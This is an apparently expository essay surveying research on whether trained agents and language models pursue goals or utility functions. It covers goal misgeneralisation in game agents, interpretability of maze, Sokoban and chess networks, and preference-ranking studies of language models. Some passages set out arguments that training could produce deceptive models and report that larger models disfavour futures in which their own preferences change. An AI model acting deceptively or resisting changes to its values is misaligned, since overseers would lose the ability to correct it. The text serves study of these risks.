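A critic answered that almost any way of setting up the possibilities makes goals compatible with human survival a tiny fraction of the total, unless we build in very specific information. For example, of all the possible weight settings for an enormous transformer, a tiny share would produce superintelligence, and only a tiny share of those would produce a friendly one. The writer replied that this was a counting argument about counting arguments. Presumably very few of the possible DNA sequences for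 an animal at least as clever as a mouse produce legs, yet evolution has produced legs repeatedly. We can infer little from a result's rarity among the possibilities when a process selects for that result.

Pope had made a similar point about people in an earlier discussion. Most possible utility functions are inconsistent with human survival, so someone who spread probability evenly over them would have predicted with great confidence that humans don't want to survive.

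The critic did not think counting settles the matter. The critic proposed starting with a very low probability that a system with random weights is friendly, then raising it for pretraining and again for later training, using numbers that were openly invented. The writer conceded that counts give some evidence, but less the further they are from how people train these systems. That seems the most useful way to treat counts, because a count at random weights describes a starting point, and pretraining could change the odds by an enormous factor in either direction.

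In some unpolished notes, David Johnston described training as starting with a prior over objectives and updating it on how well each objective's policy scores. The prior is malign if it gives a high total probability to objectives that would lead to deception and disaster. Johnston collected six arguments for a malign prior from five well-known documents on AI risk. Two of the arguments were that such objectives are simple and that they are numerous. He found none of the six conclusive. He knew of no case in which the length of code had predicted how machine learning systems behave, and he noted that naive counting would imply that generalisation is impossible.

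In one of the five documents, the researcher Ajeya Cotra argues that training on human feedback directly rewards deception, because strategies that are always honest and obedient don't earn the highest possible score. The document doesn't use the prior, and if she is right, training could produce a deceptive system even from a prior that favoured honest ones.

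## What trained game-playing and navigation agents have learned

In a small video game, researchers can separate what earned reward in training from what merely accompanied it, then see which the trained system pursues. Reinforcement learning researchers call such a system an agent, whether or not it has goals. Some agents are also small enough to examine inside. An agent might choose by a represented utility function, contain only a learned value estimate that doesn't affect its choices, or have a set of tendencies triggered by particular surroundings, such as turning towards food when food is close.

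### A coin at the end of the level

In the game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left edge of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is worth 10 points and is the only source of reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on randomly generated levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. Then they moved the coin to random places. The agents still avoided obstacles competently, but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. This is an example of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent in a new situation competently pursues something other than what its training rewarded.

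An agent that runs right will hit some coins by accident. Langosco and colleagues therefore worked out how often an agent that couldn't see the coin would miss it, and found that their agent missed it somewhat less often. *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up paper that shares the game's name, compares a trained agent with a player that picks at random between running right and two other rightward moves. The trained agent did only 3.63 per cent better, and avoiding monsters and lava could account for the difference.

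When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of the training levels, agents became much better at going for it, and more variation helped further. This is hard to explain with the counting argument, because a huge number of odd rules fit such a training set, such as chasing the coin in those particular levels and running right in all others. The simplicity argument fits the result better, since running right is probably a shorter rule than finding the coin, and finding the coin is shorter than a list of exceptions. But nobody measured the length of these rules inside the networks. Langosco and colleagues also suggest that agents may learn a stand-in for the real goal because the stand-in gives more frequent feedback.

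Agents trained in mazes failed in similar ways. One learned to reach a yellow diagonal line, then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials. Colour and shape had predicted reward equally well in training, so the reward function didn't determine this choice. Another agent earned reward for opening chests, and opening each chest used up a key. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures in the corner of the screen that showed the keys it already had. A tendency to approach anything that looks like a key explains this behaviour better than valuing open chests does.

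The CoinRun agents did contain a learned value estimate. They had an actor, which picks moves, and a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. Training makes moves more probable if they turn out better than the critic estimated. After training, the actor plays without using the critic.

The critic's estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin did not noticeably change it. Langosco and colleagues then let the agent pass through the end wall. The critic gave its highest estimates just before the wall, but the actor continued through it in all 114 trials. So the actor was not choosing moves by the critic's values and is better described as tending to move right.

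An as-if utility function is easier to find. Langosco and colleagues used Orseau and colleagues' method to estimate whether paths through a simple grid came from a goal-directed agent or from reflexes. A path that led to where the goal used to be had a probability above 99.9 per cent of coming from a goal-directed agent. The probability was about 7 per cent for a memorised route that broke down from a new starting point.

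### Which goal training finds when several fit

In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues studied an agent that never stopped learning. It earned reward by chopping down trees in a small grid. Trees grew back faster when more were standing, so the best policy was to chop sparingly. The researchers measured the agent's affinity for trees on a scale where 0 is roughly random movement and 1 is roughly the greediest possible chopping.

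At first the agent rarely chopped anything, and the grid usually held ten trees. As it improved, it kept chopping even when only one to three trees remained, and it cleared most of the 256 copies of the grid it was running in. After a long period with almost no reward, it learned to leave the last few trees alone. Eventually it chopped only when at least seven were standing, and the grids usually held six to nine. In a version where trees couldn't grow back once they were all gone, the agent wiped them out.

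The agent therefore learned a simple tendency to chop before a more complex one that depended on the number of trees. A simplicity bias would produce this sequence, but the order of the agent's experience also explains it. Early on, the agent was so bad at chopping that every improvement earned more reward, and nothing in its experience favoured chopping less.

The length of training episodes had a similar effect in another grid, where an agent collected apples for reward and shields for protection from monsters. An agent trained on 25-step episodes almost always had monsters around during training. In longer episodes, it kept collecting shields at the expense of apples after the monsters were gone, even though shields had never earned it any reward. Agents trained on 100-step episodes encountered situations without monsters during training and didn't have this problem.

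Training can miss a wrong goal if the situations that reveal it are too rare. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies this with a mouse in a maze, where the cheese is usually in the top-left corner. Suppose cheese is worth 1 and is somewhere else in one maze in a hundred. A mouse that always goes to the corner still averages 0.99, so a training method that accepts any score within 0.01 of the best may stop there. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove more generally that if the share of revealing levels is no larger than the training method's margin of error, some policy that pursues the wrong goal scores well enough to be accepted.

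In experiments with a maze game, ordinary training produced mice that went to the corner until about 10 per cent of the mazes had the cheese elsewhere. A version of the keys and chests game had a similar threshold. In a third game, where the cheese normally sat on a dish, moving it off the dish in about 1 per cent of levels was enough. The 2 per cent that was enough in CoinRun therefore does not apply to every game.

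They also tried training on levels where the agent's regret, its shortfall from the best possible score, is high. The corner-seeking mouse has a regret of 0 in 99 mazes and a regret of 1 in the other, so this method keeps training the mouse on the maze it fails. All the regret-based methods they tried in the corner game worked when 1 per cent of mazes were revealing. When given exact regrets, the most flexible method worked in all three games at every nonzero share of revealing levels they tested, down to one in 100,000. With estimated regrets, it did worse than ordinary training in the keys and chests game, because good scores were hard to reach by chance and the estimates were biased.

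These methods change the outcome by changing the training levels, while the network's prior stays the same. They also need accurate rewards in the rare situations, which designers may not have outside a game. The theorem covers which wrong goals can survive training, but not which of them the prior favours.

### What reward does to a policy

Alex Turner offered a general account of such results in a 2022 essay, "Reward is not the optimization target". He argued that reward shapes the computations inside a network, and that the trained network need not aim at reward. We can see why from the update rule of a simple training method:

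new *w* = old *w* + step size × reward × slope of ln P(action taken).

Suppose a mouse's network gives left and right a score of 0 each, so each has a 50 per cent probability. The mouse goes left and earns 1 point. If we treat the scores as the weights, the slope of the log-probability of going left is 0.5 for the left score and −0.5 for the right. With a step size of 0.1, the scores become 0.05 and −0.05, and the probability of going left rises to 52.5 per cent. A reward of 10 would have raised it to 73 per cent. The reward sets the size of the change, but the network does not have to represent the reward. The update strengthens whatever computation led the mouse left, whether it responded to cheese, the corner or something else.

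Turner and Quintin Pope developed this idea into shard theory. A shard is a computation that influences choices in situations similar to those in which reward strengthened it. An agent with several shards need not have a single fixed goal, because its surroundings affect which shard has the most influence.

One of Shah and colleagues' experiments supports Turner's claim quite directly. They trained an agent in a three-dimensional world to visit coloured spheres in the right order, alongside an expert that visited them in that order. When they replaced the expert with a partner that always used a wrong order, the agent followed the partner and collected more and more negative reward, even though its past reward was one of its inputs. Following the expert had worked so well that training put little pressure on the agent to learn to use that input.

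The claim applies less well to programs that plan with predicted rewards. MuZero, a game-playing program, uses a learned model to search for the actions with the best long-run results, so it is designed to pursue predicted reward. Turner's essay is about methods that adjust a policy without such a planner.

Another objection concerns systems that understand how their trainers score them. If the highest-scoring behavior in training sometimes differs from the intended task, a policy that aims at the score will outperform one that aims at the task. Ajeya Cotra's argument that human feedback rewards deception relies on this advantage. Turner can reply that training only strengthens computations that occur, so a system that never tries to get the score for its own sake won't become more likely to do so. How often a capable system would try is an empirical question, and experiments on a maze-solving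 mouse agent can't answer it because that agent has no concept of its own training.

### A mouse with two destinations

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer, Turner and colleagues, 2023) examined one of Langosco and colleagues' networks. The network had 3.5 million weights and was trained in mazes with the cheese somewhere in the top-right 5-by-5 corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network went to the cheese in some mazes and to the corner in others.

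Mini and colleagues looked at about 5,000 mazes, each with a square where the routes to the cheese and the corner divide. Always predicting that the mouse would go to the cheese would have been right 71.4 per cent of the time. A simple statistical model that used three distances was right 82.4 per cent of the time. One was the straight-line distance from the dividing square to the cheese, which helped predict the mouse's choice even after they accounted for the number of steps along the path. If the mouse were weighing the value of cheese against the length of the journey, the straight-line distance shouldn't matter. Its effect makes more sense if seeing cheese nearby triggers a tendency to approach it.

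The researchers examined 128 channels about halfway through the network, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers that corresponds roughly to a map of the maze. Eleven of the channels had high values at the location of the cheese. To test whether the network used these channels, the researchers replaced their values with values from another maze. This changed the most probable move at the dividing square in 40 per cent of 200 mazes when the cheese in the other maze was in a different place, but in only 11 per cent when it was in the same place.

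They could also steer the mouse by setting one of the 32,768 numbers at that stage of the network to 5.5. The mouse then often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. This worked less well for places far from the usual route to the top-right corner. Editing all eleven channels worked slightly better, and moving the cheese itself worked better still, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese.

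The edits show that the cheese channels affect the mouse's choices. But the channels represent where the cheese is, and these experiments don't show that the network computes how good reaching the cheese would be. Of the three descriptions, context-triggered tendencies fit this network best. A utility function that values both places could still describe many of its choices, but it would need an odd term for straight-line distance.

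### Routes inside a Sokoban agent

Sokoban is a harder test because the player must push boxes onto targets and can't pull them back, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied an agent whose designers gave it no model of the game and no planning procedure. Its network had three layers that ran three times before each move and kept information from one move to the next.

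Bush and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read information from a network's internal numbers. For each square of the board, one probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Both did far better than probes given only the board. Together, their predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes became more accurate when the researchers made the agent wait five moves before acting, which gave the network 15 extra rounds of computation.

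They then tried to steer the agent onto longer routes by adding the probes' directions to the network's internal numbers. They used 200 specially designed levels in which the agent could walk a short or a long way round, and another 200 in which it could push a box by a short or a long route. As a comparison, they added random directions of similar size. The table gives the share of levels that the agent then solved by the long route.

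| Layer edited | Agent's route, probe | Agent's route, random | Box's route, probe | Box's route, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The results for random directions varied widely between runs, but the gap is large in the third layer for both kinds of route.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) studied another network with this design in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* and found that they could read the routes without probes. Individual channels stood for directions, so a high number at a square in a "right" channel meant that a box there would later go right. When the researchers erased what 59 such path channels had stored from earlier moves, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6 per cent. It fell by 10.5 per cent when they did the same to the 37 other channels,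 and by 41.3 per cent when they did it to 37 randomly chosen path channels.

Taufeeque and colleagues also worked out much of how the network builds a route. Some weights start short pieces of route at boxes and targets. Others extend each piece one square at a time, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers, which spread back along a blocked route and erase its last few steps, so that another route can form. When routes conflict, the one with the higher numbers suppresses the other. The agent had trained on 10-by-10 boards, but it solved a 40-by-40 level after the researchers multiplied the weights that extend routes by 1.4. They found the same kinds of channels and weights in four other networks.

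The network is much more than a collection of reflexes, since it represents the future effects of its moves and uses those representations to choose. Bush and colleagues also describe cases where the agent seems to evaluate a route, find it unworkable and replace it. Whether that amounts to a represented utility function depends on what the network's numbers for competing routes measure. A route could win because the network estimates that it leads to a better result, or merely because it is connected and unblocked. The network has a separate output that estimates future reward, but these experiments don't show that this output determines which route wins. Researchers could test whether estimated value affects the choice by making one target worth more than another in training, then checking whether editing an internal number that represents that value changes where the boxes go.

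### Look-ahead and caution in a chess network

The chess engine Leela Chess Zero combines a neural network with a search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) switched off the search and studied the network, which proposes moves in a single pass through 15 layers. They used about 22,500 puzzles that this network solved but a weaker version did not.

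Jenner and colleagues slightly altered each position, for example by adding a piece, and copied the network's internal numbers for one square from the altered position into the original. The most revealing square was where the player's second move would land, after the opponent's reply. In the tenth layer, replacing this square's numbers had an average effect equivalent to cutting the correct move's probability from 50 to 13 per cent. The largest effect from any unrelated square was equivalent to a drop from 50 to about 37 per cent.

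"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" describes an attention head that often carries information from the square of a future move to the square where the present move lands. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting this single connection to zero cut the correct move's probability by at least the equivalent of a drop from 50 to 18 per cent. A probe could read the player's move after the present one from the network with 92 per cent accuracy. On a copy of the network with random weights, probes reached only 15 per cent, so the look-ahead seems to come from training. This comparison doesn't show how improbable look-ahead is under the prior, because that would require sampling many random networks.

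Jenner and colleagues studied one line of play and did not test whether the network compares several. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found evidence that the network considers more than one line and processes information up to seven moves ahead, though this behavior depends heavily on the position. Considering several lines is closer to choosing moves by their outcomes, but the network would also have to evaluate the position at the end of each line and use those evaluations to choose its move.

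Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) found in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* that look-ahead doesn't always determine the move. For each layer, they read off the move the network would have played if it had stopped there. In 8,648 puzzles, an intermediate layer had the right move and the final output did not, even though the look-ahead was working normally. The right move usually involved a sacrifice, and in 68.3 per cent of cases the network played a quiet move instead.

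The network also has a value output, which estimates the chance of winning from a position. Sandmann and colleagues ran it on the positions after the right move and after the move the network chose. Its estimate was higher after the right move in 97 per cent of the puzzles. Leela's network therefore contains a good value estimate, but it doesn't choose moves by comparing those values.

The researchers suspected that the last layers had learned a preference for safe play. When they adjusted the network's internal numbers to give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7 per cent of these puzzles. In a general set of 10,000, the same change led it to solve 519 more puzzles and fail 129 it had solved before. The search that produces Leela's training targets put an average of 93.1 per cent of its effort on the right move in the overridden puzzles, so the training objective did not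 cause the errors. Caution probably works well in ordinary games, and the network also applies it in rare positions where it fails. This looks like a tendency, triggered by context, that overrides a calculation.

Unlike the network alone, the complete engine chooses moves through a search that uses the value estimates, so it has a represented utility function, as AlphaGo does. With enough search, it finds the sacrifices that the network rejects. The last layer's bias toward safe moves slows the search on these puzzles, but the last layer helps on puzzles that the network already solves.

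## Whether language models have utility functions

The rules of chess define which results are good for Leela's search. Nobody gives a language model a similar rule for the wider world, so researchers look for its utility function by asking it to choose between outcomes and checking whether its choices fit a ranking. A few have also checked whether the ranking predicts the model's other behavior.

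### Every single choice fits a utility function

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked models to choose between two investment portfolios and answer with a single token, "A" or "B". To produce a token, a model gives each one in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Suppose A's logit is 2, B's is 3, and all other tokens have negligible probabilities. Then

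P(B) = e³ ÷ (e² + e³) ≈ 0.73,

so the model answers B 73 per cent of the time and A 27 per cent.

The economist Daniel McFadden used the same formula in the 1970s to describe people's choices. In his model, the person picks the option with the highest total, where the total for option *i* is

*u*ᵢ + τεᵢ.

Here *u*ᵢ is the option's fixed utility, εᵢ is a random number that changes with every choice, and τ sets how much the random part matters. If the random numbers follow the skewed Gumbel distribution, softmax gives the exact choice probabilities. In a language model, the logits take the place of the utilities and τ is the temperature, which controls how random the output is. The example above uses a temperature of 1. Lowering it to 0.5 doubles the effective gap between the logits and raises B's probability to 88 per cent.

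The match is exact, but we can learn little about preferences from it because it holds for any network that ends in a softmax, even one with random weights. It gives the parcel sorter a "utility" for each chute. When an induction head raises the logit of "Byrne", the model's utility for writing "Byrne" rises too. In the portfolio example, the utilities are for the tokens "A" and "B", and applying them to the portfolios themselves requires a further assumption.

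A single menu also cannot produce a contradiction. The utilities within it are numbers, so the preferences they define are always transitive, and the odds of A against B depend only on the logits of A and B. A model's preferences can be inconsistent only across menus, for instance when its answers to three separate questions form a cycle.

### New menus, labels and wordings

Buchanan and Foster put such questions to 12 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and seven models with public weights, whose logits they could read directly. They described each portfolio by its expected return and the standard deviation of that return. They ran six tests, each scored from 0 to 1, where 1 is perfect.

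| Test | What a consistent chooser does | Range over 12 models |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | answers with one of the labels on offer | 0.758 to 1.000 |
| Reflexivity | treats two identical portfolios alike | 0.000 to 0.836 |
| Monotonicity | prefers a higher return with less risk | 1.000 for all |
| Continuity | passes through indifference as one portfolio gradually changes | 1.000 for all |
| Transitivity | has no cycles across separate questions | 0.857 to 1.000 |
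| Independence | keeps the same odds between two options when a worse third one joins them | 0.122 to 0.920 |

The models did well on the tests that concern money and badly on the two that concern presentation. When both portfolios were identical, Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemma 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite almost always gave the same label. Buchanan and Foster note that this does no harm, since either answer leads to the same portfolio. But position also affected choices between different portfolios. The researchers asked each question twice, with the portfolios swapped, and counted how often a model gave the same label both times. The seven open models never did so when one portfolio was better in every respect. They did so in 14 per cent of pairs that traded return against risk, and in 42 per cent of pairs with equal fitted utility.

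Buchanan and Foster averaged the two versions of each question to cancel the effect of position before they looked for cycles. Someone who asks a model for advice usually asks once, in one order, so the high transitivity scores may not apply to the answers they get.

Many models also scored low on independence, though 11 of the 12 scored even lower on reflexivity. On a single menu, Gemma 4's average score of 0.122 would mean that a useless third portfolio changed the odds between the first two by a factor of about 15. Llama 3.1 8B scored highest, but its preferences are weak, with an extra percentage point of return moving its log-odds by only 0.04, compared with 1.48 for Gemma 4. The test measures how far the log-odds move, so models with weak preferences pass more easily. Buchanan and Foster found the same pattern when they fine-tuned three copies of a model on the same preference at different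 strengths. The independence score fell from 0.948 for the weakest to 0.496 for the strongest.

They also fitted a simple utility function to each model's choices:

*V* = *m* − β(*s*² + *m*²),

where *m* is the expected return and *s* the standard deviation, both in per cent, and a larger β means a stronger dislike of risk. The formula fitted the open models' logits well. Every model had a positive β, from about 0.003 for Qwen 3 8B to 0.011 for Ministral 3.

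Consider a risky portfolio with a return of 10 and a standard deviation of 30, and a safe one with a return of 5 and a standard deviation of 10. The risky one has an expected utility of 10 − 1,000β and the safe one 5 − 125β, so a model should choose the risky one if its β is below about 0.0057. Qwen's β is below this threshold, but Ministral's is not.

But Ministral's β depends on the wording of the prompt. When Buchanan and Foster replaced their conversational prompt with a terse list of the same numbers, β fell from 0.0114 to 0.0043, which is enough to reverse the choice in this example. Llama 3.1 8B's β fell from 0.0091 to 0.0002, which makes the model almost indifferent to risk. Gemma 4's stayed between 0.0044 and 0.0050 under all three wordings they tried. So some of the models have a fairly stable attitude to risk in this setting, while the attitude of others changes with the prompt.

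Position had a larger effect when the models reasoned in writing first. This was true of all four models tested this way, and in Qwen 3 8B the effect also changed direction. Llama 3.1 8B's bias towards the first option grew from 0.17 to 2.63 logits, which means that, given two equally good portfolios, it would pick the first 93 per cent of the time instead of 54 per cent.

### Ranking five hundred outcomes

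*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin et al., 2025), a paper from the Center for AI Safety, looked for utility functions over a much wider range of outcomes. The researchers wrote short descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. Then they asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they preferred, allowing only the answers "A" and "B". They asked about each selected pair 20 times, 10 in each order, and recorded how often the model chose each outcome.

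With 500 outcomes there are 124,750 pairs. Their method needs only about 9,000 of them, which it selects as it goes along, and fits a utility to every outcome. Each utility is a bell curve with a mean μ and a variance σ², and the predicted probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ( [μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)] ÷ √[σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)] ),

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve below *z*. Suppose the parrot has a mean of 0.8, a coffee mug has a mean of 0, and both have a variance of 0.5. The formula gives Φ(0.8), so the model should choose the parrot 79 per cent of the time. This is the method of the psychologist Louis Thurstone, and it differs from McFadden's mainly in the shape of the random part.

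For GPT-4o, the fitted utilities correctly predicted 92.0 per cent of choices between pairs that the fit didn't use. For a simulated model that answered at random, they predicted 50.3 per cent, so the method doesn't find a ranking in noise. Accuracy rose with the models' scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, with a correlation of 0.76. Preference cycles also became rarer as scores rose, and made up less than 1 per cent of the sampled triples in the largest models. Random strict choices would produce a cycle in a quarter of triples.

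Expected utility depends on how much better one outcome is than another, not just on their order. Mazeika and colleagues therefore asked models about lotteries, such as a 50 per cent chance of $100 and a 50 per cent chance of nothing. An expected-utility maximiser would give this lottery a utility halfway between those of its two outcomes. The gap between that prediction and the utility fitted to a model's answers shrank as models became more capable. The same happened when the question named an uncertain event, such as an election, and left the model to judge the probabilities. In toy problems where one state leads to another, more capable models gave higher utilities to states that were likely to lead to good ones.

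Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in language models "in a meaningful sense", and they find some of the values alarming. The fitted utilities implied that models would trade lives in one country for lives in another at unequal rates, although the same models deny ranking lives when asked directly. Larger models also gave lower utilities to futures in which their own preferences had changed a lot.

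Imitation could explain much of this. A language model learns to predict what people write, including how they talk about parrots, money and elections. A model that predicts what a sensible person would choose could also give consistent answers, which would become more consistent as its predictions improved. The unequal trades are harder to explain as imitation of what people openly endorse, but a model could still pick them up from how much attention writers give to different countries.

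Mazeika and colleagues also trained linear probes to predict an outcome's fitted utility from a model's activations as it processed the outcome's description. In a Llama model with 1 billion weights, the probes did little better than chance. In one with 70 billion, they predicted choices nearly as well as the fitted utilities did. The large model therefore contains something close to a ranking of the outcomes. As with the probes in the chess and Sokoban networks, to show that the model uses this ranking, a researcher would have to edit it and see the choices change. Even then, the ranking might reflect how good most people would consider each outcome.

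The question format also makes a model's preferences look more coherent. A prompt that accepts only "A" or "B" almost guarantees completeness, because the model can't answer that two outcomes are incomparable. Averaging over the two orders hides the failure of a model that always answers "A". It picks each outcome half the time, so it looks the same as a model that compared the two and found them equally good.

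In one experiment, Mazeika and colleagues went beyond forced choices. They asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire, and compared the answers with the model's fitted utilities. Larger models picked the highest-ranked option more often, though the rate was only 36.6 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B. These answers are also still stated preferences, since the model's choice has no effect on any painting.

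### Offering models what they rank highly

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, asked whether models work harder for outcomes they rank highly. They first repeated the ranking procedure with seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. The four domains were saving a number of people of a given religion, saving a number of people of a given nationality, saving a number of animals of a given species, and political policies.

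The rankings were very consistent. Zhou and Ackerman set aside 5 per cent of pairs in each domain, and the fitted utilities predicted the models' choices on them with a mean accuracy of 0.944. The lowest of the 28 combinations of model and domain scored 0.889. Models also gave higher utilities to saving more members of the same group almost without exception. (If a model's answer didn't clearly pick an option, Zhou and Ackerman counted it as half a vote for each. A refusal to rank lives would therefore look like indifference.)

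In the next stage, a model entered a writing competition with an essay, a grant proposal abstract, a report on a technical failure or an English translation of a Chinese passage. According to the prompt, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. Each trial used two prompts that differed only in this outcome, which came from the top third of the model's own ranking in one prompt and from the bottom third in the other. GPT-5.4 mini, for example, ranked saving 60 giant pandas near the top of the animal outcomes and saving one cockroach near the bottom. If the ranking worked as an incentive, the model should have written better for the pandas.

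Three other language models judged each pair of entries without knowing which outcome went with which entry. They saw each pair in both orders, could declare a tie, and decided by majority. There were 75 pairs for each combination of model, task and domain, which made 8,400 comparisons in total.

A null result could also mean that the models always write equally well or that the judges can't tell good writing from bad. Zhou and Ackerman therefore ran three other comparisons with the same tasks and judges. The first compared prompts with and without an appeal to make the greatest possible effort. The second compared prompts that described the model as "world-class" at the task with prompts that described it as "skilled". The third compared a competition whose sponsor promised to fund something harmful if the entry won with a competition that had no sponsor. The table shows how often the first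 entry in each comparison won, leaving out ties.

| Comparison | Win rate of the first | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome against low-ranked | 51.2% | 48.7 to 53.6 |
| Appeal for effort against none | 76.8% | 71.8 to 81.8 |
| "World-class" against "skilled" | 61.2% | 57.1 to 65.7 |
| Harmful outcome against none | 40.5% | 35.7 to 45.3 |

The appeal for effort clearly improved the writing in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task, while the high-ranked outcome did so in none. The appeal lengthened essays by 17 words on average and failure reports by 66, compared with 0.3 and 1.6 words for the high-ranked outcome. The judges tied on more than half of the main comparisons, as we would expect if the two entries differed only by chance.

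Zhou and Ackerman also tested several explanations under which the outcomes could still act as incentives. If the differences in utility were too small to matter, larger differences should have had more effect, but they found no reliable trend. If the models were already doing their best for every outcome, their writing for high-ranked outcomes should have been as good as their writing after the appeal for effort. It was only as good as their writing from the ordinary prompt, which was clearly worse. Turning on the models' reasoning for the essay task also made no difference.

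A model might also have doubted that the sponsor existed. Even an expected-utility maximiser that cared deeply about pandas wouldn't write a better essay for a promise it thought was fake. The experiment can't rule out such doubt, but the results for harmful outcomes make it less convincing as a complete explanation. The sponsor in those cases was just as fictional, yet the models wrote worse essays, even after Zhou and Ackerman removed outright refusals.

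That last result also limits what the study shows, because the content of a promised consequence can change how well a model writes, at least when the consequence is bad enough. Zhou and Ackerman did not take the harmful causes from each model's own ranking, and developers had probably trained the models to avoid them. The models may have learned to respond badly to harmful text in general, much as the mouse in the maze approached nearby cheese. Or their utilities may affect their work only at the extremes. Testing outcomes that each model ranks far below zero, but that no developer would have thought to train against, could help distinguish these explanations.

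Zhou and Ackerman conclude that a consistent ranking is not evidence of a motive, and that odd preferences found in forced choices are therefore not necessarily a safety concern. The first claim seems right, but the second is less secure, because a model can do harm through its choices without trying harder to get what it prefers. If someone asks a model to divide a medical budget between two countries, its ranking could affect the answer. Zhou and Ackerman cite a study by Slama and colleagues that found a similar effect. Models' preferences predicted their advice about donations and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they did tasks. Zhou and Ackerman also didn't test the most advanced models, because of the cost.

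### Following utilities that the prompt supplies

A system with no strong preferences of its own might still be good at maximising a utility function that someone gives it, like the depot machine that computes expected utilities. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on six small language models with 2 to 12 billion weights.

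In one of their cases, a university has to decide whether to offer a student academic support. The model first reads the student's record and estimates the probability that the student will drop out. Then, in a new conversation, it reads the same record with the cost of each mistake, and gives both a probability and a decision. If *p* is the probability of dropping out, offering support has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × the cost of unnecessary support, and holding back costs *p* × the cost of a missed dropout. Support is the better choice when

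*p* ≥ cost of unnecessary support ÷ (cost of unnecessary support + cost of a missed dropout).

If unnecessary support has a loss of 100 and a missed dropout has a loss of 1,000, the threshold for offering support is a dropout risk of 100 ÷ 1,100, or about 9 per cent. When a model predicts a 30 per cent risk, offering support is the better choice because its expected loss is 70, compared with 300 for not offering it. If the two losses are swapped, the threshold is about 91 per cent, and the same prediction no longer justifies support.

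Yamin and colleagues used 200 cases like this one, with five pairs of costs and eight ways of describing them, such as buying insurance or placing a bet. When the models had to answer immediately, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they had just given. Larger models were hardly better. Stating the costs also shifted the models' probabilities by 16 to 24 percentage points on average, after allowing for random variation. In expected-utility theory, the cost of a mistake does not affect how likely the student is to drop out.

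Written reasoning helped the larger models a lot. Three of the six contradicted their own probabilities in only 5 to 8 per cent of decisions when they worked through the costs first. This fits the earlier point that written reasoning gives a model more opportunity to compare options. The smaller models still contradicted their own probabilities in 15 to 50 per cent of cases.

The models were also poor at noticing when they didn't have a utility function to follow. In another experiment, Yamin and colleagues replaced one or both costs with an irrelevant sentence of the same length in half the cases. Models that answered immediately were right about what, if anything, was missing in 11 to 43 per cent of cases, below the 50 per cent they would have scored by always saying that nothing was missing.

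These failures come from small models on problems with two actions. According to Yamin and colleagues, earlier evaluations that compared the leading models' stated beliefs with their actions found the models fairly coherent, though imperfect. The study is most useful for separating consistent answers about parrots and mugs from the ability to combine a probability with a cost. A model can do the first and still fail at the second, so success on one test shouldn't count as success on the other.

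### One model as several agents

All these experiments look for one utility function per model. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2026) describes a network as a group of agents with different utilities. Each agent *i* is a probability distribution P*ᵢ* over possible outputs, and its utility for an output is the logarithm of the probability it gives that output. The paper uses the logarithm because language models learn by raising the log-probability of their training text.

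The group combines its members by adding their utilities, with weights β*ᵢ* that sum to 1, and applying softmax to the total. This gives

P(output) ∝ P₁(output)^β₁ × P₂(output)^β₂ × …

Lee and colleagues then ask when every member's average utility is higher under the group's distribution than under the member's own.

Suppose a language model answering a complaint contains two agents. Both assign 80 per cent probability to an apology. The first assigns 19 per cent to an explanation and 1 per cent to a refund, and the second reverses these figures. With equal weights, the group apologises 90 per cent of the time and gives each of the other answers 5 per cent of the time. Each agent's average utility rises from −0.54 to −0.51, because the group gives their shared favourite more often and the answers they disagree about less often.

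With only two possible outputs, the two agents in a group can't both gain, because the group's probability for each output lies between theirs. If one agent apologises 90 per cent of the time and the other 60 per cent, the group apologises at a rate somewhere in between, so the second agent gets more of what it favours and the first gets less. Lee and colleagues prove this for any two different agents. They also prove that groups in which every member gains exist whenever there are at least three outputs. If the group instead picks one member at random to answer, the members can't all gain, however many outputs there are.

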